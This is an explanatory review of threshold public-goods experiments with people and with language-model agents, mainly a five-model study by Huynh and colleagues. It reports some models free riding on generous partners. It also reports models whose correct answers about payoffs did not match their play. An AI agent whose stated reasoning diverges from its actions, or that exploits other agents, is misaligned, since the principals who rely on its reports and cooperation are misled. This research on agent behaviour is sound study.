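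Each round also brings at least one random event, such as a dust storm or a crop failure. Players don't know in advance what events are possible or how many rounds they must survive. When health falls below 65, they face two events per round, and below 35 they face three, so neglect makes further damage more likely. Players can chat throughout the game.

Only 15 of 41 groups survived, and eight of those had suffered no major shock. In 15 of the 26 groups that failed, players never made up for the health lost in a round, so a single unlucky surprise can't explain those failures. The other 11 did so at least once.

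Janssen and colleagues excluded eight games in which software had replaced a player who dropped out. In the remaining 33, surviving groups chatted about 10% more per round than the others, and 32% more during rounds with serious damage. Their members also scored slightly higher on a questionnaire measuring concern for other people's rewards. Attitudes to risk and concern for the future made no clear difference. People who care more about the settlement may also talk more about it, so the link with chat doesn't prove that talking saved these groups.

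The experiment can't show whether surprises reduced cooperation, because no groups played without them. Players were also competing for points and a place in the next round of a tournament with a $1,000 prize, which gave them a reason to neglect the settlement even if they knew what was coming. The seven groups that survived major shocks show that cooperation is possible under this kind of uncertainty. But Janssen and colleagues also review earlier experiments, and of the studies they list on external shocks, all but one found that they reduced cooperation.

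### When to expect collapse

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each feature matters. A direct test would hide the location of the threshold from players in the Colombian fishing game and change nothing else. Another would let players in the ten-round contribution game see only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who was free riding.

On present evidence, collapse is most likely when players don't know how much effort is enough and a player loses more than they gain from one more unit of effort. Uncertainty does the most harm when moderate effort gives almost no protection, as in the one-shot game in Magdeburg. It does less harm when the possible thresholds include some that a moderately generous group would reach anyway, as in McBride's game and in the 2026 experiment with a low average threshold.

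Cooperation should hold up better when players know a level of effort that they can manage and that will keep them safe, even if they don't know whether or when the danger will arrive. The chance to talk makes collapse less likely, but one exchange of proposals and pledges did not prevent it in Magdeburg. Collapse isn't certain even when all the conditions for it are present, as the Vienna groups that faced the widest range showed.

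## Language-model agents when the threshold is known

People who know exactly how much effort will prevent a catastrophe often make that effort, though less reliably when they can't communicate. To test whether language-model agents do the same, Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 ten-round collective-risk games with the usual target of 120 units. They used five models of the kind a business might use to run many agents at once: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. At high risk, groups of four of these models reached the target more often than groups of people had. They reached it about as often at low risk, where the effort wasn't worth making.

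### The benchmark and the zero-risk test

The probability of losing everything after a missed target ranged from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. For players who care only about average earnings, when the risk passes 50%, the best contribution rises from zero to the fair share of 20 units, which is half of each player's money.

Giving at a low but positive risk isn't necessarily a mistake, because a cautious player may prefer a certain 20 units to a gamble on 40. Huynh and colleagues calculated how cautious that player would have to be. In a standard model of risk aversion, money *w* is worth *w*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is zero for a risk-neutral player and rises with caution. The certain 20 units are the better choice if

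γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

which gives 0.85 at a risk of 10%. That is a lot of caution. Offered a coin flip between 40 units and nothing, such a player would accept about 0.4 units in cash instead. But it is possible, so a model that gives the fair share at 10% risk might simply be very cautious.

When the risk of catastrophe is zero, a model that still gives 20 units is following a habit, because neither caution nor concern for others can explain the gift. All players keep whatever they haven't given, whether or not the group reaches the target, so even the most cautious player prefers 40 certain units to 20. Giving doesn't help the other players either, because money in the pool is never returned and benefits nobody.

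### Groups of identical players

In self-play, where copies of one model fill all six positions, each model played ten games at each risk level. The table shows the average amount each player gave over the whole game, and the number of groups that reached the target at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. The last column gives expected earnings averaged over all eleven risk levels.

| | Given at 0% | Given at 10% | Given at 50% | Given at 90% | Groups reaching 120 (of 10) | Earnings per player |
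|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 10, 10, 10 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10, 10, 10 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 8, 8, 7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 10, 10, 10 | 5.0 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | 0, 0 or 10, 10 | 25.5 |

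Every model except Grok 4.20 gave about the fair share at every positive risk. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also gave when there was no risk. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at zero risk and its usual 20 units at 10%, so its contribution depended on whether there was any risk but not on how large the risk was.

Human groups playing by the same rules in 2008 reached the target in none, one and five of ten games at these three risks, so people responded to the stakes, unlike most of the models. At 90% risk, the models' habit of splitting equally gave them an advantage, because players who all expect an equal split don't have to work out who pays. At 10% risk, the habit left them worse off. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players kept 20 units each, but would have kept an average of 36 by giving nothing.

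Models with the same success rate left their players with very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game, but Grok 4.20 players kept only a quarter as much. Their pool passed the 120-unit target around round 7 on average, and each player then put in another 13 unnecessary units. At 90% risk they finished with 1.8 units, less than the average of 4 that players would keep if nobody gave anything. Some of this excess may come from addition errors, since players had to work out the pool's total themselves, but Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have kept track of it. In the last round, its players gave nothing 89% of the time when the pool already held 120 units, and 12% of the time when it didn't.

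Qwen3-235B failed in the opposite way. Its players gave 2 units in 99% of their decisions in the first nine rounds, but 95% of them gave nothing in the tenth. A typical group entered the last round exactly on schedule, with 108 units, and added nothing more. Only two of the 110 groups reached the target, but all 110 would have reached it if every player had repeated their ninth-round contribution. Players stopped giving just as often when their contribution was needed as when the others' fair shares would have been enough, so they were not trying to free ride.

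GPT-5.6 Luna's failures also came at the end. Across the five models, all 121 groups that missed the target at a positive risk had kept up with the required pace through round 9. Human groups that know the threshold can recover from a slow start by giving more later, but no group can make up for a shortfall in the last round, when all players move at once.

### Changing the prompt

The basic prompt used loaded wording and mentioned an equal split twice, so it could have produced the habit by itself. Huynh and colleagues changed these features separately.

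Deleting the two mentions of an equal split did not significantly reduce any model's average contribution. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still gave 2 units per round, an amount it could calculate by dividing the target. The deletion raised contributions from two models. Qwen3-235B players gave 35 units instead of 18 and reached the target every time, but their average earnings halved. Grok 4.20 players gave all 40 units in nearly every case.

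Neutral wording made little difference either. Telling the players that only their own final cash payoff mattered had more effect. The table shows the average amount given per player, first with neutral wording alone and then with that goal added.

| | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 → 0.3 | 20.9 → 19.8 | 21.2 → 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 → 1.4 | 20.0 → 20.2 | 20.0 → 20.0 |
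| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 → 0.2 | 19.4 → 7.7 | 19.4 → 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 → 4.8 | 18.9 → 6.4 | 18.6 → 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 → 36.7 | 39.4 → 36.7 | 40.0 → 38.7 |

Once they had a goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped giving at zero risk. Their earlier contributions there look more like a guess about what the experimenter wanted than a failure to understand the game. At 10% risk, however, both gave the fair share. Only GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the benchmark, giving little at 10% risk and the fair share at 90%. With the goal, its players could expect about 29 units at 10% risk, compared with 20 from giving the fair share and 36 from giving nothing.

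These results are probably more informative about AI negotiators than those from the basic prompt, since a principal would normally tell an agent whose interests to serve. But Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal, and only in self-play. They also didn't test an instruction to maximize the group's earnings, so it isn't clear whether the models responded to having a goal or to being told to be selfish.

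The averages varied less across prompts than the way each model failed. Under one rewording that kept all the rules, Grok 4.20 players gave 21 units instead of 35. The share of Qwen3-235B players who gave nothing in the last round ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the prompt. Someone who tested only one prompt could easily conclude that a model reliably gives too much, or reliably stops giving, when another prompt would have shown different behavior.

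### Correct answers and unchanged play

A model might give the same amount at every risk level because it can't work out what the risk implies. To check this, Huynh and colleagues paused some games to ask the model questions, using separate calls so that the answers couldn't affect play. For the important question, the model had to say which of two plans for the whole game leaves the player with more on average. In the first plan, the player gives 2 units per round, the group succeeds and the player keeps 20. In the second, the player gives nothing, the group fails and the player keeps 40 unless disaster strikes.

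Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. All three changed their answers as the risk changed, but the same players gave an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen3-235B always answered that giving nothing pays more, which is wrong at 90% risk, but then gave 18 units.

The question is easier than the game because it gives both outcomes and leaves out how the other players might react. But if the five partners stick to their fair shares, the player's choice in the game is between the same two plans, so a correct answer should have been useful. Huynh and colleagues note that a very cautious agent could give the right answer and still pay without contradicting itself. They treat the results as a gap between models' answers and their actions, not as evidence of what the models compute.

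All five models answered every one of 3,600 questions about the rules correctly, including the two that played worst. Interviewing an agent before using it is therefore not enough to check how well it will play.

### Partners who follow fixed rules

Self-play can't show whether an agent adapts, because an agent that matches its partners and one that always gives 2 units produce the same game. Huynh and colleagues therefore had one model play with five scripted players, which always gave nothing, always gave 2 units, always gave 4 units, or copied the group's recent average.

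When the model's partners always give nothing or always give 4 units, it can't affect whether the group succeeds, so it earns the most by giving nothing. When they always give 2 units or copy the group, it earns the most by giving nothing if the risk is below 50%, and by giving 20 units in total if the risk is above 50%.

In all 1,000 such games, the model gave something. Its play was exactly optimal in only 186 of them, all games in which its habit of giving 20 units happened to be the best choice.

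Some early giving is reasonable because the model didn't know that its partners followed a script. Its giving after the outcome was settled is a stricter test. With partners who always give 4 units, the outcome is settled by round 6 at the latest. With partners who give nothing, it is usually settled when round 6 ends, because six players giving the maximum in the last four rounds would add only 96 units. The table shows how many units the model gave before and after the outcome was settled, and what it earned with the generous partners, where the most it could earn was 40.

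| | Partners give nothing: before, after | Partners give 4: before, after | Earnings beside partners who give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7, 0.1 | 14.2, 1.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6, 0.2 | 10.9, 0.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5, 0.0 | 4.5, 0.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8, 12.1 | 12.3, 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6, 11.1 | 16.7, 16.2 | 7.1 |

Three models almost completely stopped contributing once their contributions were useless, so habit doesn't fully explain their behavior. GPT-5.6 Luna also cut back early when its partners were generous. The other two kept contributing, and Qwen3-235B gave more when its partners gave nothing (30 units) than when they gave their fair share (18).

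The models responded to partners far more than to risk. For every model except Grok 4.20, partner type accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across the three fixed-amount scripts, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, accounted for at most 5%. For an ideal player in the same games, risk would account for half. Grok 4.20's total contributions depended mainly on its own first move, which it made before it knew anything about its partners and which explained 74% of the variation. It opened with 4 units in about half of its games and with 2 in the rest, and then tended to repeat that amount.

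### Mixed groups

Real negotiations would rarely consist of six copies of one model. In another 1,500 games, Huynh and colleagues tested every pair of models in every possible split of the six positions, at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. The table shows how often a group of identical players reached the target, and what happened when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them.

| | Six identical players | Five players and one Qwen3-235B |
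|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 60 of 60 | 11 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47 of 60 | 9 of 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite groups always succeeded in self-play, but most failed when a single partner stopped contributing in the last round. If five players each give exactly 20 units and the sixth gives 18, the group misses the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 players gave about 21 units each, which was enough to cover the gap.

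The surplus costs little and protects a player's earnings when the group includes a different model. At 90% risk, a Claude Haiku 4.5 player had expected earnings of 18.9 units when it played with copies of itself and 18.6 when one of its partners was Qwen3-235B. For a Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite player, the same change lowered expected earnings from 20.0 units to 9.2. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite does better in self-play, but a principal who doesn't know who the other players will be might prefer the agent that slightly overpays. Some of the Magdeburg students who knew the threshold also gave a little extra to be on the safe side.

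Qwen3-235B was in 323 of the 385 mixed groups that missed the target. If it had contributed 2 units wherever it contributed zero in the last round, 298 of those groups would have reached the target, assuming the other players' contributions stayed the same.

A player that contributes more than its share can also rescue a group, but it keeps less for itself. Groups of five Qwen3-235B players and one Grok 4.20 player succeeded in 25 of 30 games, whereas groups of six Qwen3-235B players failed in all 60. The other models exploited Grok 4.20's extra contributions. In groups with five Grok 4.20 players, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 14.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 16.1. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped giving once the pool was full, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the beginning.

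Other research also suggests that self-play overstates how cooperative agents are. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that models cooperate more with similar models in a set of games that includes a repeated public goods game.

### Which agents would spread

If users copy whichever agent earns the most, the mix of agents will change over time. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the earnings from their games. Each agent is more likely to copy the model of another agent, chosen at random, if that model has earned more than its own. Occasionally, a new model enters and either takes over the population or disappears.

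When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to give slightly less than its partners. In the long run, groups chosen this way would reach the target 47% of the time at 90% risk, compared with 76% if one of the five models were picked at random. In a population of 30, regrouped at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took over almost completely at risks of 50% and 90%, and its groups always succeeded.

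The earnings at 90% risk explain the reversal. When one Qwen3-235B player joins five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players, it earns an average of 9.5 units and they earn 9.2. Everyone is much worse off than before, but the newcomer earns slightly more than the others, so they copy it. In a population of 30, most Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents are in other groups and still earn 20 units. Their overall average is about 18, almost twice what the newcomer earns, so Qwen3-235B doesn't spread.

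A population of seven or eight was large enough for this switch. At 10% risk, Qwen3-235B won in both populations. The winners also depended on which models were available and how strongly agents favoured higher earners, so the simulation is more useful for showing a mechanism than for predicting which products will succeed.

### Strategies for groups of hundreds

Calling a model in every round becomes expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program that played the game. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and the other half for a "Selfish" one. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games.

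One game has a known threshold, but its rules differ from those of the usual collective-risk game. In each of 20 rounds, a player either keeps one point or gives it up. If at least half of the players give up their point, everyone receives two points. Otherwise nobody receives the two points, so the loss from missing the threshold is certain. A player gains by giving only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contributor short. The group earns the most when exactly half of its members give, so players can reach that result and contribute equally only by taking turns. They would have to coordinate this without talking, knowing only how many players gave in the previous round.

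The instruction had a large effect on giving. Across all the possible histories of a short four-player game, Collective strategies called for giving 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, and Selfish ones 19% to 24%. Groups did best when about half of their members had Collective strategies. Too many players gave when the share was higher, and earnings fell when it was lower, especially in larger groups.

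Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of others who earned more. They measured welfare on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. In groups of four, 18% of users ended up with Collective strategies and welfare was 57%, far above the 14% these groups would have scored if nobody ever gave. In groups of 64, only 9% of users had Collective strategies and welfare was 23%, slightly below the 24% they would have scored if nobody ever gave.

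A larger population helped the fair-share model in the simulation by Huynh and colleagues, but a larger group did harm here. These findings are compatible because adding more groups of six lets successful groups be compared with failing ones, while making each group bigger reduces the chance that any one player decides the outcome and makes randomly drawn groups more alike.

The strategies were fixed programs that could react to earlier rounds but not change their approach. To save money, Willis and colleagues had the models write them with little reasoning. The exact results depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners, but larger groups remained at greater risk.

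### Smaller and stronger models

Huynh and colleagues tested only five models, so their results could reflect an unusual selection. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. These ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In their collective-risk game, ten players receive 10 tokens in each of ten rounds, the target is 100 tokens and the risk is 50%. Reaching the target takes just one token per player per round. (The paper gives 1.25, which would be right for eight players.)

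Some small models gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round, which leaves a player with at most 13 of the 100 tokens received. If nobody gave anything, players would keep 50 on average. The prompt showed the running total, so losing count can't explain why these models gave so much. Several larger models gave a more sensible 1.0 to 2.1 tokens per round. Across six games, larger models also came closer to what was best for the group, while versions that reason before answering did no better or worse than the others.

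This makes Grok 4.20's overpayment seem less unusual. It is only weak evidence about the fair-share habit, because Kumar and colleagues tested a single level of risk, at which reaching the target was clearly worthwhile. Play in this game was also a weak predictor of practical teamwork. When the same models analysed data in teams, the models that had given more in the game wrote reports that were very slightly more accurate but less complete.

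The models in all three studies are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Huynh and colleagues used versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 that don't reason before answering. Only these two kept paying when it was useless and did badly on the question about payoffs. More reasoning might therefore help, but the study used one model per company, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

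The closest evidence on stronger models comes from other games. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with exploitative ones. They distinguished between partners more sharply than non-reasoning models did. Most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested also adapted to their partners, but they didn't respond to the size of the risk, which the experiment with reasoning models didn't vary.

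How much a model cooperates may depend more on which company developed it than on its capability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated less than 7% of the time. Developers can also change how much a model cooperates. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), teams made up of copies of a small Qwen model never reached the threshold in a public goods game before they were optimized for the group's welfare, and reached it at least 99% of the time afterwards.

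The experiment by Huynh and colleagues also has narrower limits. All the prompts were in English, and the players couldn't communicate. Each condition had ten games, which is enough to reveal a model that always fails but not to measure small differences. Some of these games were exact duplicates. In the eight self-play conditions where the researchers counted distinct games, the average ranged from 4.6 to 8.2 out of ten. The threshold was always known, so a model could find a reasonable contribution by dividing 120 by the number of players and rounds, which it couldn't do as simply if the prompt gave only a range.

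## Language-model agents when the threshold is hidden or uncertain

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given language-model agents a range of possible thresholds and varied its width, so nobody knows whether their cooperation breaks down at the dividing line, as it did among the students in Magdeburg. Researchers have varied other kinds of uncertainty. For example, *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) varies whether ten agents in a public goods game know when it will end. A few studies hide the threshold or move it during play, but their games differ from Barrett and Dannenberg's in ways that change whether contributing is in an agent's interest. These studies are indirect evidence, as are studies of how models play ordinary public goods games and how they react to unknown odds.

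### A hidden threshold with exact feedback

The closest test is one of six games in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026). Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, play for 20 rounds. Each agent can contribute up to 20 tokens per round to a shared project and keeps the rest. The project pays nothing until the group has contributed 800 tokens in total. It then pays 400 tokens per round, split equally, until the game ends.

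The prompt describes the threshold as hidden but doesn't give its range, the size of the reward, or the number of agents or rounds. But the agents are uncertain about the threshold only in the first round, because after each round they learn how many more tokens the group needs. The Magdeburg students, by contrast, learned the threshold only when they could no longer change their contributions.

An agent in this game also gains by free riding when everyone knows how many more tokens the group needs. A group that gives 100 tokens per round reaches 800 in eight rounds. Another 100 tokens would bring the reward forward by one round, which is worth 400 tokens to the group and 40 to each agent. An extra token therefore returns about four tokens to the group and 0.4 to the agent that gives it. In the one-shot game with poker chips, by contrast, players who know the threshold gain by giving their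 share if the others do too.

Ilami and Heydari varied how much agents could see of one another's contributions, with 12 games at each of seven levels. They scored each group by its total earnings, counting early rounds slightly more than later ones. Groups averaged 3,628 when agents saw no individual contributions and 2,793 when they saw all of them. If the score includes the tokens that agents keep, as the rules imply, a group that never gave anything would score about 2,570, and one that reached the threshold as fast as possible and then stopped giving would score about 5,500. By these estimates, groups that saw no individual contributions achieved little more than a third of the possible gain over giving nothing, and groups that saw all of them achieved less than a tenth.

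As visibility increased, scores dropped to a low point at 40 of the 90 possible observation links, recovered almost completely, and then fell again. Ilami and Heydari suggest that seeing others' contributions can spread free riding but can also help a group coordinate to reach the threshold. Results varied much more between games at intermediate levels of visibility, so the recovery may be partly due to chance. In a stag hunt with the same model, where the prompt stated that all ten agents had to cooperate, visibility made no significant difference.

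The spread of low contributions resembles what happened in the ten-round game in Magdeburg, where players who didn't know the threshold gave less after others had given little. This doesn't show that uncertainty caused the free riding, because no agents played the same game with the threshold of 800 stated in the prompt.

Groups can miss a hidden target even when nobody gains by free riding. In another of the six games, each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group tries to make the sum match a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the last sum was too high, too low or correct. Judging by the scores, groups missed by about 67 on average without visibility and by 44 with full visibility.

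*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with people in a guessing game of this type. Some people, 4% of players in small groups and 19% in large ones, kept the same guess for an entire game, which made it easier for the others to adjust. No language-model agent did this. If ten agents all react to the same message that the sum is too low, they can easily overshoot. In a threshold game, that would waste money but keep the group safe.

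### A threshold that moves

*The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025) combines a moving threshold with unreliable information about it. In a typical game, five agents start with a threshold of 30 units per round. Reaching it funds a public good worth 100 units, or 20 per agent. Each unit contributed costs the giver one or two units. The threshold can jump by five or ten units at random intervals, and the agents read conflicting reports before they decide. One analyst may warn that the threshold could rise to 40 while another insists that it is still 30.

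The agents then exchanged messages. Some groups voted on a single amount for everyone to pay, and in others each agent chose its own contribution. The table shows how often groups funded the good, averaged over five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2.

| Changes in the threshold or reward | Everyone pays the same | Each agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 81% | 92% |
| Moderately frequent | 75% | 90% |
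| Almost constant | 71% | 87% |

Frequent changes to the threshold reduced success only moderately. One likely reason is that self-interest still favoured contributing. With 20 units at stake for each agent, self-interest favours contributing if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 20 units at a cost of one per unit, or 10 units at a cost of two. If the threshold may have jumped by five in either direction, the range is 10 units wide, which is narrow enough at either cost. If it may have jumped by ten, the range is 20 units wide, which is narrow enough only at the lower cost.

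The agents also had instructions about how generous to be. Some were told to be willing to give more than their fair share, and others to make small, safe contributions. The least varied groups, in which every agent aimed to meet the threshold exactly, did worst. They funded the good in 70% of rounds with a vote and 85% without. A group with no margin fails as soon as the threshold rises. Huynh and colleagues observed the same weakness in groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents.

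These figures should be treated with some caution. When the agents voted, they were all supposed to contribute the same amount, so their contributions should have been equal. Yet Wu and Ito report more inequality in those groups (0.19) than in groups whose agents decided individually (0.125). Each setting also had only five runs.

An AI negotiator that receives conflicting reports about the threshold would have to decide which to believe before deciding how much to give. The Magdeburg students didn't have this problem, since they could trust the range they were given. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which models whether groups benefit from paying for information about a threshold, argues that misinformation may be a more pressing source of uncertainty than nature.

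### Late rewards and unknown shocks

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* presents the Phase-Transition game, in which a group has to contribute for some time before contributing brings any return. An agent that contributes early risks losing its money if the others stop before the profitable phase begins. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B drifted into free riding and stayed there, while groups of Llama3-8B reached the profitable phase.

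The study treats Qwen2.5-7B as the better reasoner and concludes that reasoning ability doesn't guarantee cooperation. The result supports that conclusion but can't show that reasoning caused the free riding, because the two models differ in many other ways. Both are also small and old compared with the models a company or government would use in late 2026.

Messages with specific, numerical commitments made cooperation higher and more stable, whereas vague slogans helped only a little. Specific pledges didn't prevent catastrophe in the Magdeburg groups facing the widest range, but those students had no later rounds in which to check one another's promises and respond.

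In Port of Mars, the game about a settlement that faces random events, players don't know which events can happen and therefore how much damage to prepare for. In *A Generative Port of Mars*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen replaced the human players with language models to see whether a simulation could stand in for large and varied groups of people. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) develops the approach and notes that the agents have no memory of earlier games, so the set of possible events remains unknown to them however often they play.

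Port of Mars players are in a position closer to the Colombian fishers' than to the Magdeburg students'. They can protect themselves against unknown shocks by keeping the settlement's health high, and everyone can see how high it is. Success in the game would therefore be little evidence of what agents do when they can't tell how much effort is enough.

### Free riding in ordinary public goods games

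When the range of possible thresholds is wide, the players face a prisoners' dilemma, so results from public goods games without a threshold are relevant. If the threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips and the group's total contribution is already within that range, another expensive chip returns a fifth of its cost to the player who gives it and twice its cost to the group as a whole. Ten players would face the same returns in an ordinary public goods game that doubled every contribution and split the result equally.

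*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games where agents could use punishments and rewards to enforce cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) connects the effect of reasoning on cooperation to a disputed finding that people give on impulse and become greedier when they think it over. It also describes the opposite possibility, that reasoning could help a model look past its immediate gain and consider what happens if everyone free rides.

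In later studies, reasoning did not always make models less cooperative. It made no overall difference to cooperation among the models Kumar and colleagues tested, and the reasoning models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* still cooperated with generous partners.

Models that do little reasoning can also free ride. Ilami and Heydari tested agents in an ordinary public goods game in which each token contributed returned five tokens to the group and half a token to its giver. Judging by the scores they reported, Qwen2.5-7B agents gave about 13 of their 20 tokens per round when they couldn't see one another's contributions, and about six when they could see all of them. The prompt even mentioned that everyone is better off when contributions are high.

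Competition between users could have a similar effect. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, selfish strategies came to dominate large groups in both an ordinary public goods game and the threshold game.

If reasoning makes agents better at following their incentives, uncertainty should affect reasoning agents more than it affects people. If they expect others to do the same, they should contribute reliably when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and give nothing when it is wide. Many students still gave something when the range was wide.

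### Unknown odds and caution

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave language models, including small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, a classic test of attitudes to ambiguity. The models chose whether to bet on a ball drawn from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from an urn with 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most chose the urn with known proportions nearly every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. The preference isn't fixed, since one method of inducing sadness weakened it in two of the models.

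The urn test doesn't show whether such a model would contribute more or less when the odds are unknown, because in a threshold game the agent can't just choose the known urn. Suppose the threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips, with unknown odds. An agent that always prepares for the worst acts as if the threshold were 200. If the other nine players give 20 chips each, the agent also gives 20, because that guarantees it €30, including the separate €20, while giving nothing could leave it with €25.

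But if the others give only 15 each, the agent can't bring the total to 200, so it assumes the catastrophe will happen anyway and gives nothing. Extreme ambiguity aversion would turn the prisoners' dilemma back into a coordination game, in which either everyone gives 20 chips or everyone gives none.

Ordinary risk aversion is a less plausible reason for agents to give so much when the odds are known, because it would have to be extreme. If the other nine players give 20 chips each, an agent would need a γ of about 12, counting the separate €20, to give 20 as well instead of withholding its expensive chips. By comparison, a γ of 0.85 would justify paying the fair share at a 10% risk in the ten-round game. If models gave 20 chips each under known odds, habit or concern for the group would be a more likely cause.

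### Derived predictions for the widest range

Nobody has run the 100-to-200 treatment with language models, but its payoffs allow exact predictions for different kinds of agents. Agents that maximize their own earnings, and expect the others to do the same, would give nothing. Other agents might aim for the average threshold of 150, or the highest possible threshold of 200, and split it equally. The table shows what each player would earn on average, including the separate €20, calculated from the payoffs rather than measured in experiments.

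| What the ten agents give | Group total | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | €16 each |
| 10 chips each | 100 | 0% | €20 each |
| 15 chips each | 150 | 50% | €25 each |
| 20 chips each | 200 | 100% | €30 each |
| Nine give 15, one gives nothing | 135 | 35% | €22 for the nine, €28 for the one |
| Nine give 15, one gives 10 | 145 | 45% | €24 for the nine, €29 for the one |

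Agents that split the average threshold equally would clearly do better than the students did. But half of their groups would still suffer the catastrophe, and each agent could be exploited, because a player who gives nothing while the other nine give 15 each expects €3 more than if everyone gave 15.

That player could do even better by giving ten chips. Once the total is within the range, a cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns €0.20 to its giver, so a selfish agent should buy all ten. Ten chips was the most common contribution among the students facing this range. An agent that gives ten might be compromising between its own interest and the group's, or it might be acting selfishly with optimistic expectations about the others, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

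The fair-share habit that Huynh and colleagues observed suggests that agents would give 15 or 20 chips each, because the corresponding group totals are easy to divide by ten. Telling an agent to maximize its own earnings should lower its contribution, especially if the model reasons about its incentives. But when all the players are copies of one model, even a selfish agent has a reason to give 20 chips. If it expects its copies to choose whatever it chooses, it will compare only the first four rows of the table, where 20 chips each earns the most. This argument fails if its partners are people or other models.

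### An experiment to test the predictions

Several explanations could fit a result from the 100-to-200 treatment alone, but Barrett and Dannenberg's five ranges together could distinguish between them. The next table shows the derived group totals for ten agents of each kind. Its last column shows how many chips a single agent would have to give to earn the most if its nine partners always gave 15.

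| Possible thresholds | Agents maximize own earnings | Agents split the average | Agents split the highest value | Best reply to nine partners giving 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 or 0 | 150 | 150 | 15 |
| 145 to 155 | 155 or 0 | 150 | 155 | 20 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 150 | 160 | 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 150 | 165 | 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 150 | 200 | 10 |

Agents that split the average threshold among themselves wouldn't respond to uncertainty, and agents that split the highest possible threshold would give more as the range of possible thresholds widened. Only agents that follow their own incentives would stop giving at the dividing line.

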